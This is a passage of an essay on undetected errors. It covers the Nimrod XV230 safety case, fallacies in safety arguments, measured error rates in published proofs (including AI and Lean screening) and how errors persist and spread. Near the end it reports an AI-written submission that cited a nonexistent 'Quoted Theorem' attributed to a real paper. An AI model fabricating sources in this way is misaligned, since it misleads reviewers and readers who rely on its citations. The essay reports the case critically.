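Work on the safety case began in April 2001, and in September 2002 new regulations made such cases compulsory for military aircraft. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes a passage of the review that puts the cost at over £400,000. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and the ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team the third. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

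BAE Systems was supposed to identify and assess the hazards. When it handed over its work in 2004, 40% of them were still "Open", meaning nobody had finished dealing with them, and 30% were "Unclassified", meaning they had no risk rating. Many had only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire involving the hot ducts, was both open and unclassified.

The project team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Such ratings usually combine an accident's severity with its likelihood. A fire that can destroy the aircraft has the highest severity, so only a very low likelihood could justify the rating. This fits the team leader's evidence at the inquest, as reported by Army Technology. He said that the explosion had been graded "improbable", and that it should have had a higher grade, which would have required further action.

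To call the fire improbable, the team needed to know how often fuel leaked in the bay and how often the ducts failed. But *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, criticises the ministry's managers because nobody monitored the trend in leaks or analysed past duct failures. The rating therefore relied on older and weaker judgements. Engineers had accepted the ducts in 1969 and 1979 and the refuelling equipment in 1989. A series of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had alarmed nobody, and people had come to see leaks as normal. BAE Systems had not properly assessed H73.

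In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in an argument. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies the kinds that occur in practice. An obvious defeater for the Nimrod safety case appeared in November 2004, four months before the case was complete, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but H73 kept its rating.

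### How "safe anyway" became the conclusion

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Written out as an argument, their reasoning would look something like this:

1. The Nimrod has flown for 30 years, so it is safe.
2. A safe aircraft has no serious uncontrolled hazards, so the open entries in the list must be unfinished paperwork.
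3. We can therefore rate them as tolerable without much new evidence.
4. Every hazard is now tolerable, so the Nimrod is safe.

Step 4 only repeats step 1, though it looks like the result of four years of analysis. Anyone who read only the list of hazards and their ratings would have seen just steps 3 and 4, and would have had no reason to suspect that the argument was circular. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave called military safety cases in general "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their authors argued that equipment was safe instead of asking how it might be dangerous.

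Thirty years of flying is still evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds. If a fleet has a certain kind of fatal fire once every 30 years on average, the chance of going 30 years without one is about 37%, so a clean record of that length is quite compatible with a fire in the next few years. The record is also useful only if conditions stay the same. By 2005 the Nimrods were old and flying much more often because of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The permanent refuelling equipment had been in use for only about half of the aircraft's service life, so the earlier years were poor evidence about refuelling overflows.

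Long experience was poor evidence that any single step was correct, as with the classification of finite simple groups. The safety of XV230's crew depended on the judgement about H73 being right.

### Three organisations relying on one another

BAE Systems and two other organisations approved the safety case before the accident. Either of the other two would have found the open hazards by reading it carefully.

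| Organisation | Its role | What Haddon-Cave found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | wrote phases 1 and 2 | gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified |
| Project team | customer, and author of phase 3 | put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully and signed them off |
| QinetiQ | independent adviser | sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical meeting and signed off without reading any of the reports |

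According to Haddon-Cave, the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The project team had assurances from the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the approval of the independent adviser, QinetiQ. QinetiQ had the same assurances, and the project team, as the customer, raised no objection. BAE Systems could point out that both had accepted its work. Neither of the later approvals added anything to the first, though to an outsider the three would have looked like separate checks. Grunwald's theorem had a similar problem once it had two published proofs with the same error, although Whaples had at least worked through the mathematics himself.

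The engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, probably knew the most about how often fuel leaked, but none of them helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

The project team also had too little supervision. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how the ministry's logistics organisation set out to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Over the same period the ministry abolished the post of RAF chief engineer, gave up full airworthiness audits and removed a layer of senior officers above the team's leader, who said he felt "abandoned". A 1998 report had warned about low staffing and declining experience in the Nimrod force, but these concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting about the report as "crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave thought the cuts partly explained the team's failures but did not excuse them.

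In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems admitted and apologised for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. This admission was narrower than the review's finding that the company had deliberately withheld information from its customer.

### Fallacies in other safety arguments

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in safety cases for systems that had not failed. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers independently read each argument and marked the reasoning they thought was faulty, then agreed on a final list.

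The three arguments were for letting aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, treating all of European airspace as one system, and storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation, where it would have to stay safe for ten million years.

| Safety argument | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
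| Whole European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Swiss waste storage | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the fallacies in the vertical separation case involved evidence that was irrelevant to the claim. For example, the case gave four statements in support of the claim that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of them established only that someone had specified various parts of the training, which could also be true of a bad training programme.

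In the airspace case, both reviewers objected to the inference that if each region is safe, the whole airspace is safe. That inference leaves out the handover of aircraft between controllers in neighbouring regions. The proof for OCB2 had failed in much the same way, because two sound components were unsafe in combination. The Nimrod's fuel pipes and hot ducts also had to be assessed together, since the danger came from having them in the same bay.

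The sample is too small, and too dependent on what was public and easy to read, to show how common fallacies are. Both airspace documents were also preliminary. The disagreement between the reviewers is more informative. They agreed on only 8 of the 45 fallacies, though partly because reviewer A stopped marking one faulty inference after its first few appearances. In the whole-airspace case, reviewer B found 8 fallacies, including 4 of the 10 that reviewer A had found. If B was equally likely to find any fallacy, B found about 40% of them, so there were about 20 in total and both reviewers missed about six. This is a very rough estimate, but it suggests that one careful reader is not enough.

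Greenwell and colleagues used these readings and five general lists of fallacies to compile a list of 33 for reviewers of safety cases to look for. It includes circular argument, in which a claim reappears as one of its own premises, and ignoring available counter-evidence, which seems a fair description of how the project team treated the ruptured duct on XV227. They left out wishful thinking because it was unlikely to appear explicitly, and they assumed that authors do not set out to deceive. Both choices make sense for a list meant for checking a text. But the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" caused harm without anyone having to write it down, and BAE Systems concealed how much work was unfinished. A reviewer who only looked for fallacies in the document could have missed both problems.

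### Did the method fail?

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would think about managing risk instead of assuming the aircraft was safe. He wanted the ministry to write them itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and each aircraft to have a single concise case. He also wanted an independent authority in charge of military airworthiness.

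Doing the work in-house would not have been enough for the Nimrod, because the ministry's own team rated hazard H73 as tolerable. Involving front-line crews might have made more difference, since someone from Kinloss could have questioned the word "improbable".

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes Nancy Leveson as probably the best-known critic of safety cases as a method. The paper disagrees with her, arguing that safety cases are crucial to safety but only if people use them effectively, and it cites Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a properly prepared case would have saved XV230. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when properly used, and blamed the way people had come to use them as a "comfort blanket".

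Regulators have mostly agreed with him. The British military's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still requires safety cases for aircraft, and its chapter on common pitfalls uses the Nimrod as an example. ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, has an appendix on the accident. It tells inspectors that a safety case should clearly identify its weaknesses and that its future users should help prepare it. It also asks owners to disclose any use of AI in drafting the text or compiling the arguments, and to check that the results are suitable.

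The same bad practice keeps recurring, which makes it hard to blame the practice alone. Lord Cullen heard similar complaints during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. He reported in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case began. Witnesses described railway safety cases that outside consultants had written mainly to satisfy the regulations. One former inspector said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. If a method often goes wrong when ordinary organisations use it, that is a reason to doubt the method as well as the organisations.

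The claim that safety cases work when prepared properly is also hard to test, because after any accident a defender can say that the safety case was not prepared properly. A fair test would have to judge the quality of the cases before anyone knew which systems would fail. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* asks what research could show how far, and in what circumstances, safety cases serve their purpose.

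## How often accepted proofs contain errors

Famous failures such as Grunwald's theorem and OCB2 show that an accepted proof can be wrong, but not how often this happens. Measuring the error rate would require choosing accepted proofs without knowing which were faulty and checking every line, which nobody has done on a large scale. The available figures mostly describe published papers or preprints in general, few of which become results that specialists treat as settled. The figures also use different definitions of error. Some include any serious mistake in a proof, some only false statements, and some anything an AI system flagged.

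### Bergman's reviews

The best-known figure comes from *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2022). Lamport used reviews that George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, wrote for Mathematical Reviews, a publication that describes new papers for other mathematicians. Few of its reviewers read the papers carefully, but Bergman did. Lamport went through 51 of Bergman's reviews in the 1990s and all 84 about 25 years later.

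| | First 51 reviews | All 84 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Serious error in a proof or result | 17 (33%) | 28 (33%) |
| False result | 8 (16%) | 11 (13%) |

Two of the eight false results in the first group were false because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had also found errors. Direct measurements of how often errors spread between papers are rare, but this one is based on very few results, and Bergman was unusually likely to notice such links because he had reviewed both the faulty papers and the papers that used them.

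Lamport counted a mistake as an error only if the author had believed the incorrect statement, which excludes misprints but requires guessing what the author was thinking. He got the same total of 17 on both readings, which reassured him somewhat, but on the second reading he couldn't decide about one review and classed it as error-free to match the earlier total.

The 84 papers were not a random sample, since all of them were in ring theory, Bergman's area of expertise. Lamport knew of no reason to expect other fields to be very different. Even with a random sample of that size, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 23% to 43%. Bergman may also have missed some errors, which would make the true rate higher.

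People often misquote the result. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), Lamport apologised for having said in talks that a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems, when he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems. The difference matters to anyone who cites a paper only for its conclusion, because 13% of the papers had a false result, not a third.

### Rivin's machine screening

In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) used AI to examine far more papers than any person could read. The papers came from arXiv, the online repository where mathematicians post their work, often before peer review. The system compared each paper's argument with a proof of its own and gave a verdict such as "paper wrong, model correct" or "both wrong".

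| Field | Papers | Papers flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and overview (partial sample) | 403 | 55 | 13.6% |
| Dynamical systems | 20,666 | 2,347 | 11.4% |
| Numerical analysis | 23,761 | 2,271 | 9.6% |
| Category theory | 3,720 | 228 | 6.1% |
| Geometric topology (partial sample) | 446 | 16 | 3.6% |

Rivin does not report how many of these 4,917 flags a human checked or confirmed, and he gives no false-alarm rate. He started with mathematics because, as a mathematician, he could better judge the system's output there.

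The examples suggest that false alarms were common. Rivin highlights seven flagged papers by Leonhard Euler. The verdict on four of them was "both wrong", meaning that the system's mathematics had failed too. One of the four concerns infinite sums of powers of *x*. The system's counterexample used the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, which it described as having "unbounded gaps", although the gaps are never larger than 2. In category theory the model got 8.5% of the theorems wrong, which is higher than the share of papers it flagged.

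The paper's figures also conflict. Rivin gives the total as over 37,000 papers in one place and over 65,000 in another, while the table adds up to 48,996. He reports an error rate of 6.1% for category theory but also discusses why the field had no errors. The rates measure how often one AI system disagreed with a paper, and they can't be converted into an error rate without a human check of even a few hundred flags.

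### Why corrections and retractions undercount

A count of published corrections includes only errors that somebody has confirmed, but Joseph Grcar, who studied how many papers later receive a correction, wrote that few errors are reported this way. His paper was the only relevant one Lamport found when he searched for data on error rates.

Bergman's reviews suggest that many errors go uncorrected. Of the first 51 papers Bergman reviewed, 17 contained errors, while two were written solely to correct errors that Bergman had reported in earlier reviews. Other corrections may have appeared that Bergman didn't review, so these figures don't give a proper correction rate.

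A correction appears only if someone reads the proof closely, recognises the mistake and tells the author or the journal, who then have to act. Even then, a journal has little reason to retract a paper over a gap that the author can repair. OpenAI's withdrawal of three manuscripts within a day was unusually quick.

Some errors are caught after a journal accepts a proof but before it is published, so they leave no published correction. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Hans Rademacher that a journal had accepted and scheduled for May 1945. Carl Siegel found a flaw, and Rademacher withdrew the paper at the last moment.

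Other corrections exist but are hard to find. In 1960 Paul Erdős estimated how many different numbers appear in a large multiplication table. His proof used a result outside the range where it applies. Karl Norton pointed this out, and Erdős corrected the proof in a 1980 paper with András Sárközy that had a different title and subject. The following year Erdős wrote to Brent about the 1960 result but didn't mention the correction. Brent learned of it only forty years later, by following a chain of references.

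### A false identity and the proof built on it

Brent also traces an error from one author to another. It begins with two infinite sums. The zeta function ζ(*s*) adds up 1/*n*ˢ for every positive whole number *n*, and the prime zeta function P(*s*) adds up 1/*p*ˢ for the primes only. In 2016 Vassilev-Missana published a theorem in a refereed journal that amounts to

2/ζ(*s*) = 2 − 2P(*s*) + P(*s*)² − P(2*s*).

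The identity is nearly right. Euler showed that 1/ζ(*s*) is the product of 1 − 1/*p*ˢ over all primes *p*. Multiplying this out gives 1, minus a term for each prime, plus a term for each pair of different primes, minus a term for each set of three, and so on. Stopping after the pairs and doubling the result gives the right-hand side above. Vassilev-Missana had left out the terms for products of three or more different primes, starting with 2 × 3 × 5 = 30.

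A calculator is enough to find the error. At *s* = 2 the left side is 12/π², or about 1.2159, and the right side is about 1.2230. Brent recommends checking identities numerically whenever convenient.

Léo Agélas did not notice the problem. In a preprint that he also submitted to a journal, he used Vassilev-Missana's argument to prove a more general lemma, from which he deduced the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in number theory. He sent the preprint to Brent in March 2021. Brent checked the lemma for the ordinary zeta function, where it becomes the same false identity. Agélas's proof therefore fails, but the hypothesis could still be true.

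One of Brent's own errors also misled Donald Knuth. In a 1976 paper on a method for finding greatest common divisors, Brent gave a formula that lacked a small term. His numerical check missed the error because his computer worked to about eight decimal places and the missing term was smaller than one part in 100 billion. In 1997 Knuth used results from the paper while revising *The Art of Computer Programming*, a standard reference work, and calculated a constant that differed from Brent's value in the fourteenth decimal place. Knuth's value was wrong. Brent had calculated his by a more direct method that didn't use the faulty formula.

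### Divided powers

Formalisation gives another kind of evidence. One example comes from crystalline cohomology, a theory that number theorists use to study equations modulo a prime *p*. The theory needs expressions like *xⁿ*/*n*!, but *p*! is zero modulo *p*, so one cannot divide by it. The theory instead uses divided powers, which are elements that behave as *xⁿ*/*n*! would.

Norbert Roby worked out much of the theory of divided powers in the 1960s. Mathematicians had relied on it for decades when Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández, who were formalising it in Lean, found that one of Roby's lemmas was faulty. The argument could be repaired, so crystalline cohomology, which uses divided powers, remained valid.

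### The two-Higgs-doublet error

The next case involves a false theorem in particle physics. The Standard Model contains one Higgs field, of a type called a doublet, and a popular extension adds a second. The potential energy of the two fields must be stable, meaning that it can't fall below some fixed value. *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* (Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, 2006) gave a criterion for stability that became a standard reference.

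They wrote the potential as

*V* = *K J*₂ + *K*² *J*₄,

where *K* measures the overall strength of the fields and can be any positive number. *J*₂ and *J*₄ depend only on a direction **k** = (*k*₁, *k*₂, *k*₃) of length at most 1. According to the 2006 paper, the potential is stable exactly when every direction passes a test: either *J*₄ is positive, or *J*₄ is zero and *J*₂ is not negative.

If a direction passes, *V* has a lowest value in that direction. But there are infinitely many directions, and their lowest values may have no lower bound. When *J*₂ is negative and *J*₄ is positive, the lowest value in a direction is −*J*₂²/(4*J*₄), which can be far below zero if *J*₄ is close to zero.

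Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, found a potential that passes the test in every direction but is unstable. It has *J*₂ = *k*₂ and *J*₄ = (1 − *k*₁)². It passes because *J*₄ is zero only when *k*₁ = 1, and then *k*₂ has to be 0. In the directions with *k*₁ = cos *t*, *k*₂ = −sin *t* and *k*₃ = 0, the lowest value of *V* is about −0.84 for *t* = 1, about −100 for *t* = 0.1 and about −10,000 for *t* = 0.01. This value falls without bound as *t* approaches zero, so the potential is unstable.

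Maniatis and colleagues have since corrected their paper and thanked Tooby-Smith in a footnote. The missing condition is that one constant *C* must satisfy *J*₂² ≤ *C J*₄ in every direction where *J*₂ is negative and *J*₄ is positive. This condition is needed only in what they call the marginal case, where *J*₄ and *J*₂ are both zero in some direction and no direction fails the test.

Tooby-Smith expects little effect on later papers, because the marginal case is rare and many physicists consider only the *J*₄ part when they study stability. This is plausible, but he did not go through the papers that cite the theorem, unlike Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith, who did so for Baker's.

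He chose the paper because he expected it to be correct and easy to formalise. It was one of the first research papers in physics that anyone had tried to formalise, and he worries that many others would fail too. We can't estimate how many from one case, and people are less likely to write a paper about a formalisation that finds no errors.

### Google DeepMind's Formal Papers

In December 2026 Google DeepMind released a much larger collection, made up of research papers in mathematics and computer science that its Gemini 4 model had translated into Lean. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) cites an outside count of 27,939 papers on December 5. *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, by miho on the Czech site Root.cz, puts the number at 25,031, with 90% of the papers dating from 2021 to 2026.

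When the model could not prove a statement, it sometimes looked for a counterexample and had Lean check it. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) reports that 1,109 papers, about 4% of the collection, are labelled as containing key results that were refuted. About 75% have comments on minor issues, such as differences in wording. AI agents reviewed the records, and nobody had contacted the papers' authors.

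The refutations vary in seriousness. In a paper on Bayesian learning, several theorems assumed that a quantity called the loss reaches a minimum. The model gave a counterexample, a loss that keeps falling towards zero but never reaches it. It then added the missing condition and proved the corrected theorems.

A 2025 paper in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* may have a deeper problem. According to miho, the paper implies that certain averages approach 1, but in the model's example their real part stays at one half. The model found a way around this problem, but not around several others in the paper. It also disputed three claims in a 2026 conference paper on computational complexity. That paper adds a rule to a proof system to make it more powerful, but according to the model, the rule already follows from the existing ones. The model offered no repair.

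Google DeepMind warns on its *Formal Papers* website that Lean has checked the proofs, but people still need to check whether the formal statements match the papers. A valid counterexample may refute only the model's mistranslation of a result. The model may also have missed a condition stated elsewhere in the paper, or used an old version. If one key result in 25 became false when the model translated it, that alone would produce a 4% refutation rate.

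A paper that wasn't refuted may still be wrong. The collection adds known results it has no proof of, called "megatheorems", as axioms, so some proofs depend on theorems that Lean has not checked. The model might also have proved a theorem by a different route, leaving the paper's own argument untested. The 4% is therefore a poor measure of how often proofs have gaps, which were the more common kind of error in Bergman's reviews.

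### When authors check the objections

Authors can often settle what a statement in their paper was supposed to mean. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that formalises a paper with its authors' help and asks them to approve any repair that would substantially change a main result. Its developers tried it on three of their own papers. In one, about estimating the effects of a treatment under extreme conditions, five of the seven results did not hold as printed.

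The five failures came from two separate mistakes. The first was in a formula for the treatment effect, whose proof needed a stronger assumption than the paper stated. In the tool's counterexample, the formula gives 3/2, while the true effect is 3/4. Three other results relied on this formula and inherited the error, though their proofs also had other errors. The second mistake was in a lemma about an estimator. The developers accepted weaker statements of all five results, and Lean then verified the whole paper. In another of their papers, 15 of 29 results needed some revision.

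These errors are better confirmed than most in the larger collections, but three papers by one group are not a representative sample of the literature.

| Source | What it examined | What it counts | Result | Human confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamport | 84 papers reviewed by Bergman | serious errors in proofs or results | 33% of papers | one expert reader |
| Lamport | the same 84 papers | false results | 13% of papers | one expert reader |
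| Rivin | 48,996 arXiv papers | objections by an AI system | 10% of papers | no count given |
| Google DeepMind | 25,000 to 28,000 papers | key results refuted in Lean, as translated | about 4% of papers | authors not contacted |
| *PaperFormalizer* | one paper with seven results | results that fail as printed | 5 of 7 results | the paper's authors |

Lamport's figures are the most useful of these for estimating how often a newly published paper is wrong, despite the small sample. The rate for accepted proofs may be lower, because a widely used theorem gets more readers and more chances to conflict with other results. But no one has measured that rate, and people who use a theorem often don't read its proof.

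### Do flawed proofs usually have true conclusions?

Many mathematicians would find these numbers less alarming than they look, because they expect a theorem to be true even if its proof contains a mistake. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that collects many examples, states that "although the proofs are usually wrong, the results are usually right", but acknowledges that the evidence is anecdotal. Ralph Boas, who edited Mathematical Reviews, reportedly said that most of the new results in the papers reviewed were true, but that perhaps half the proofs were plain wrong.

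Another example in the essay comes from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota. When German publishers prepared David Hilbert's collected papers, they found so many errors that they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. In three years she fixed them all without major changes to the theorems, except in one late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets.

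Lamport's data give weaker support. Bergman reported no false result in 17 (61%) of the 28 papers with errors, though some of those 17 may have contained false results that he didn't recognise. The chance that a paper with a serious error had a false result was therefore at least 39%.

Many theorems with flawed proofs are probably still true, because mathematicians usually test a statement on examples before they try to prove it, and drop it if an example fails. By the time they write a proof, they already have evidence for the theorem that is independent of the proof. This also explains why a flawed proof can seem convincing to its author.

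Known errors are a biased sample of all errors, because a single counterexample can expose a false theorem, while a gap in the proof of a true theorem is found only if somebody reads the proof. Suppose that 80 of 100 flawed proofs have true conclusions. If people discover half of the false theorems but only a tenth of the gaps in proofs of true ones, they will know of ten false theorems and eight true ones. True conclusions would then seem to be a minority among flawed proofs, although they make up 80% of them.

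Fame has the opposite effect, because when the proof of a well-known theorem fails, people work hard to find another, and their success becomes well known too, as with the four-colour theorem. Few people will spend years on an obscure theorem, so it may stay unproved and be counted as neither true nor false. Hilbert's papers are also a poor guide to ordinary ones, since his judgement about what was true was exceptional.

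The answer also depends on whether a corrected theorem counts as the same theorem. Roos's theorem, Grunwald's theorem and the two-Higgs-doublet criterion were all false as printed. Roos's is true with an extra hypothesis, Grunwald's with its exceptions listed, and the criterion with its missing condition. All three survived if corrected versions count, but a paper that used one of them in a case the correction excludes has lost its proof.

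Main theorems are probably wrong less often than the lemmas used to prove them. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, held up when Axiom formalised it, although some of the published claims behind it were false. This is some reassurance to a mathematician who cites a famous theorem, but much less to one who borrows a technical lemma.

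## What makes an error persist, spread or stop

Some of the errors in the earlier cases lasted less than a day, and one lasted 46 years.

| Error | Time undetected | Was the statement false? | What depended on it | How it came to light | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe's four-colour proof, 1879 | 11 years | no | the four-colour theorem itself | Heawood drew a map on which the method fails | the five-colour theorem and single colour swaps |
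| Grunwald's theorem, 1933 | 15 years | yes | the theorem that central simple algebras are cyclic | Wang tested a lemma | the theorem on algebras; Grunwald's theorem with exceptions |
| Roos's theorem, 1961 | 40 years | yes | results about inverse limits | Neeman built a counterexample | a version for categories with a generator |
| Baker's theorem, 1970 | 46 years | unknown | results in more than a dozen other papers | Duval noticed a flaw in the argument | the case of finitely many singular values |
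| Voevodsky's lemma, 1992–93 | about 7 years | yes | much of motivic cohomology | Voevodsky lectured on the proof | a weaker lemma and all the applications |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem, about 1990 | about 8 years, then 15 more before Voevodsky agreed | yes | little, since others avoided it | Simpson found a counterexample | Grothendieck's original idea |
| Mason's quasithin typescript, about 1980 | about 9 years | no | the classification of finite simple groups | specialists noticed missing subcases | everything, after a new proof in 2004 |
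| Proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, 1986 | 40 years | only a step in the proof | the same classification | AI agents formalised it | the theorem, by another route |
| OCB2's security proof, 2004 | 14 years | yes | an ISO standard and products using it | Inoue and Minematsu reread the proof | secrecy against an attacker who only listens |
| Two-Higgs-doublet criterion, 2006 | about 20 years | yes | studies of Higgs stability | Tooby-Smith formalised it | the criterion with one more condition |
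| OpenAI's paper on Weil classes, 2026 | less than a day | unknown | two other manuscripts | someone noticed a wrong sign | no proof so far |
| Lean's kernel bug, 2026 | 3 days after the false Collatz proof; the bug was older | yes | every result Lean had checked | Gopinathan shortened the false proof | results that pass a corrected kernel |
| Nimrod safety case, 2005 | 18 months | yes | the decision to keep flying | XV230 exploded | nothing of the claim about fire |

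Only errors that somebody found can appear in this table, so a typical error may last longer. In this small group, false statements lasted about as long as true ones with bad proofs. Wang, Voevodsky, and Inoue and Minematsu all found errors while going over existing proofs for teaching or study, and formalisation exposed two more. People who only cite a theorem neither go over its proof nor formalise it.

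### Why errors persist

Trust in a proof often spreads from one expert to the next. In Atiyah and others' *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, a collection of letters about speculative work, the historian Jeremy Gray writes that the problem is usually a network of people endorsing a claim rather than one author claiming too much. Referees recommend the paper, and others who believe it give lectures about it. A newcomer who hears the claim from several people may assume that each has checked it. Gray also mentions that the eminent judges Karl Weierstrass and Charles Hermite overlooked a major mistake in Henri Poincaré's prize essay on celestial mechanics, and that Poincaré found it himself.

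Doubts spread less evenly. Plus Magazine reports Kevin Buzzard's view that knowing which results to believe requires access to the experts who form the consensus. Specialists quietly stopped using Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem after 1998, but someone outside their circle could have kept citing it.

A proof's length only partly explains how long an error in it survives. Length helps explain the quasithin case, where few people had a copy of the 800-page typescript. But two of the three longest-lived errors in the table were in three-page papers, and the faulty step in OCB2's proof had only two sentences of explanation. Readers may assume that someone has already checked a proof that short.

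A gap can last even longer when mathematicians believe the conclusion. Morris Hirsch, another contributor to the letters, describes Carl Friedrich Gauss's 1799 proof that every polynomial equation has a solution in the complex numbers. Gauss assumed that a branch of a polynomial curve that enters a region must leave it again, and remarked that nobody, to his knowledge, had ever doubted this. The assumption is true, so no counterexample could have exposed the gap. Gauss left it in place when he reworked the proof fifty years later, and it wasn't filled until 1920.

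Finally, checking brings little reward. In *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing*, Stoimenow (2012) describes finding an error in the proof of one of a monograph's main results. Nobody had noticed it for about 15 years, although no other proof was available and other papers depended on the result. In 2007 Stoimenow sent the editor an eight-page note that repaired most of the damage. The monograph's authors dismissed it, and the editor replied that corrections had to come from the authors. By June 2012 at least eight other journals had rejected the note. One referee thought the correction deserved to appear somewhere but doubted that it would interest readers outside the specialty. The essay gives only Stoimenow's side of a long-running dispute with one of the monograph's authors, and it names none of the people involved.

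A reader who checks a proof and finds it correct has even less to show for the work. Hirsch twice saw a reliable mathematician doubt an old proof by George Birkhoff, work hard to correct it, and then find that it was already correct.

### How errors spread

An error does the most damage in a result that many others use. John D. Cook quotes the mathematician Doron Zeilberger as saying that most papers are "leaves in the web of knowledge", which nobody will ever use to prove anything else. Zeilberger thinks the results people use repeatedly are mostly lemmas whose proofs are transparent once known. Cook adds that papers that others rely on get more scrutiny and are more likely to be correct.

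That may be true on average, but Voevodsky's lemma was not transparent, and Grunwald's mistake was in a lemma too. Bernstein lists another example, a 2010 proof by Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio in quantum information theory. In 2022 they and five others, Mario Berta among them, reported an error in it that put several established results in question. (The proof had lasted twelve years.)

A proof assistant makes these dependencies measurable. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, extracted a graph of 308,129 definitions, theorems and other items from Lean's main library, with 8.4 million links between them. Lean adds 74% of these links automatically, so they don't appear in the code people write. The second most used item is the rule that everything equals itself, which 69,580 others use directly, more than a fifth of the library. The famous Chinese Remainder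 Theorem isn't in the top 100. The items with the most dependents are mostly parts of Lean's language and basic definitions, which many people know well. In ordinary mathematics, a heavily used lemma can be much harder to check than these.

The second way errors spread is that people cite work without reading it, so a faulty lemma such as the one in Grunwald's thesis goes unnoticed. AI systems can also cite a theorem that doesn't exist. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a submission that attributed a "Quoted Theorem" to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth. The theorem was essentially the statement the submission was supposed to prove, and all three reviewers noticed that Guth's paper contained nothing of the kind.

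Errors can also build up within one project. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) describes work with an AI system that produced wrong results as fluently as right ones. When the author used a wrong intermediate result without checking it, the contradiction appeared far from its cause. The most damaging mistakes came from postponing these checks.

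An unstated hypothesis can spread an error even when the theorem's proof is sound. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) lists slips of this kind in one of the leading journals, almost all trivial. One is in Manjul Bhargava's 2025 theorem about polynomials of degree *n* with leading coefficient 1 and other coefficients that are whole numbers between −*H* and *H*. According to the theorem, at most a constant times *H*ⁿ⁻¹ of these polynomials have less than the full symmetry among their roots. This is false for *n* = 2, where the bound is a constant times *H*. A quadratic has less than full symmetry when it factors as (*x* + *r*)(*x* + *s*) with whole numbers *r* and *s*, and the number of such pairs with a product of size at most *H* grows like *H* log *H*, which is faster than *H*. A specialist knows to exclude quadratics, but a program that applies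 the printed statement literally could deduce something false from it.

### The arithmetic of a hundred ancestors

Hirsch suggested, not entirely seriously, rating each theorem's validity from zero to one, based partly on the ratings of the theorems it uses. Belief in a theorem would also decline if thirty years passed without an independent proof. This rule would have cast doubt on Roos's theorem in 1991 and on Baker's in 2000, years before anyone found the errors. But it would have increased confidence in Grunwald's theorem in 1942, when Whaples published a mistaken second proof.

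A simplified version of Hirsch's calculation is easy. Suppose a theorem depends, directly or indirectly, on 100 earlier results. If each has a 1% chance of a flawed proof, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 proofs are sound is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A flawed proof may still have a true conclusion. If only one flawed proof in twenty has a false conclusion, each ancestor is false with probability 0.05%, and the chance that all 100 statements are true is

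0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

So the theorem probably has a flawed proof somewhere among its ancestors, but probably no false statement.

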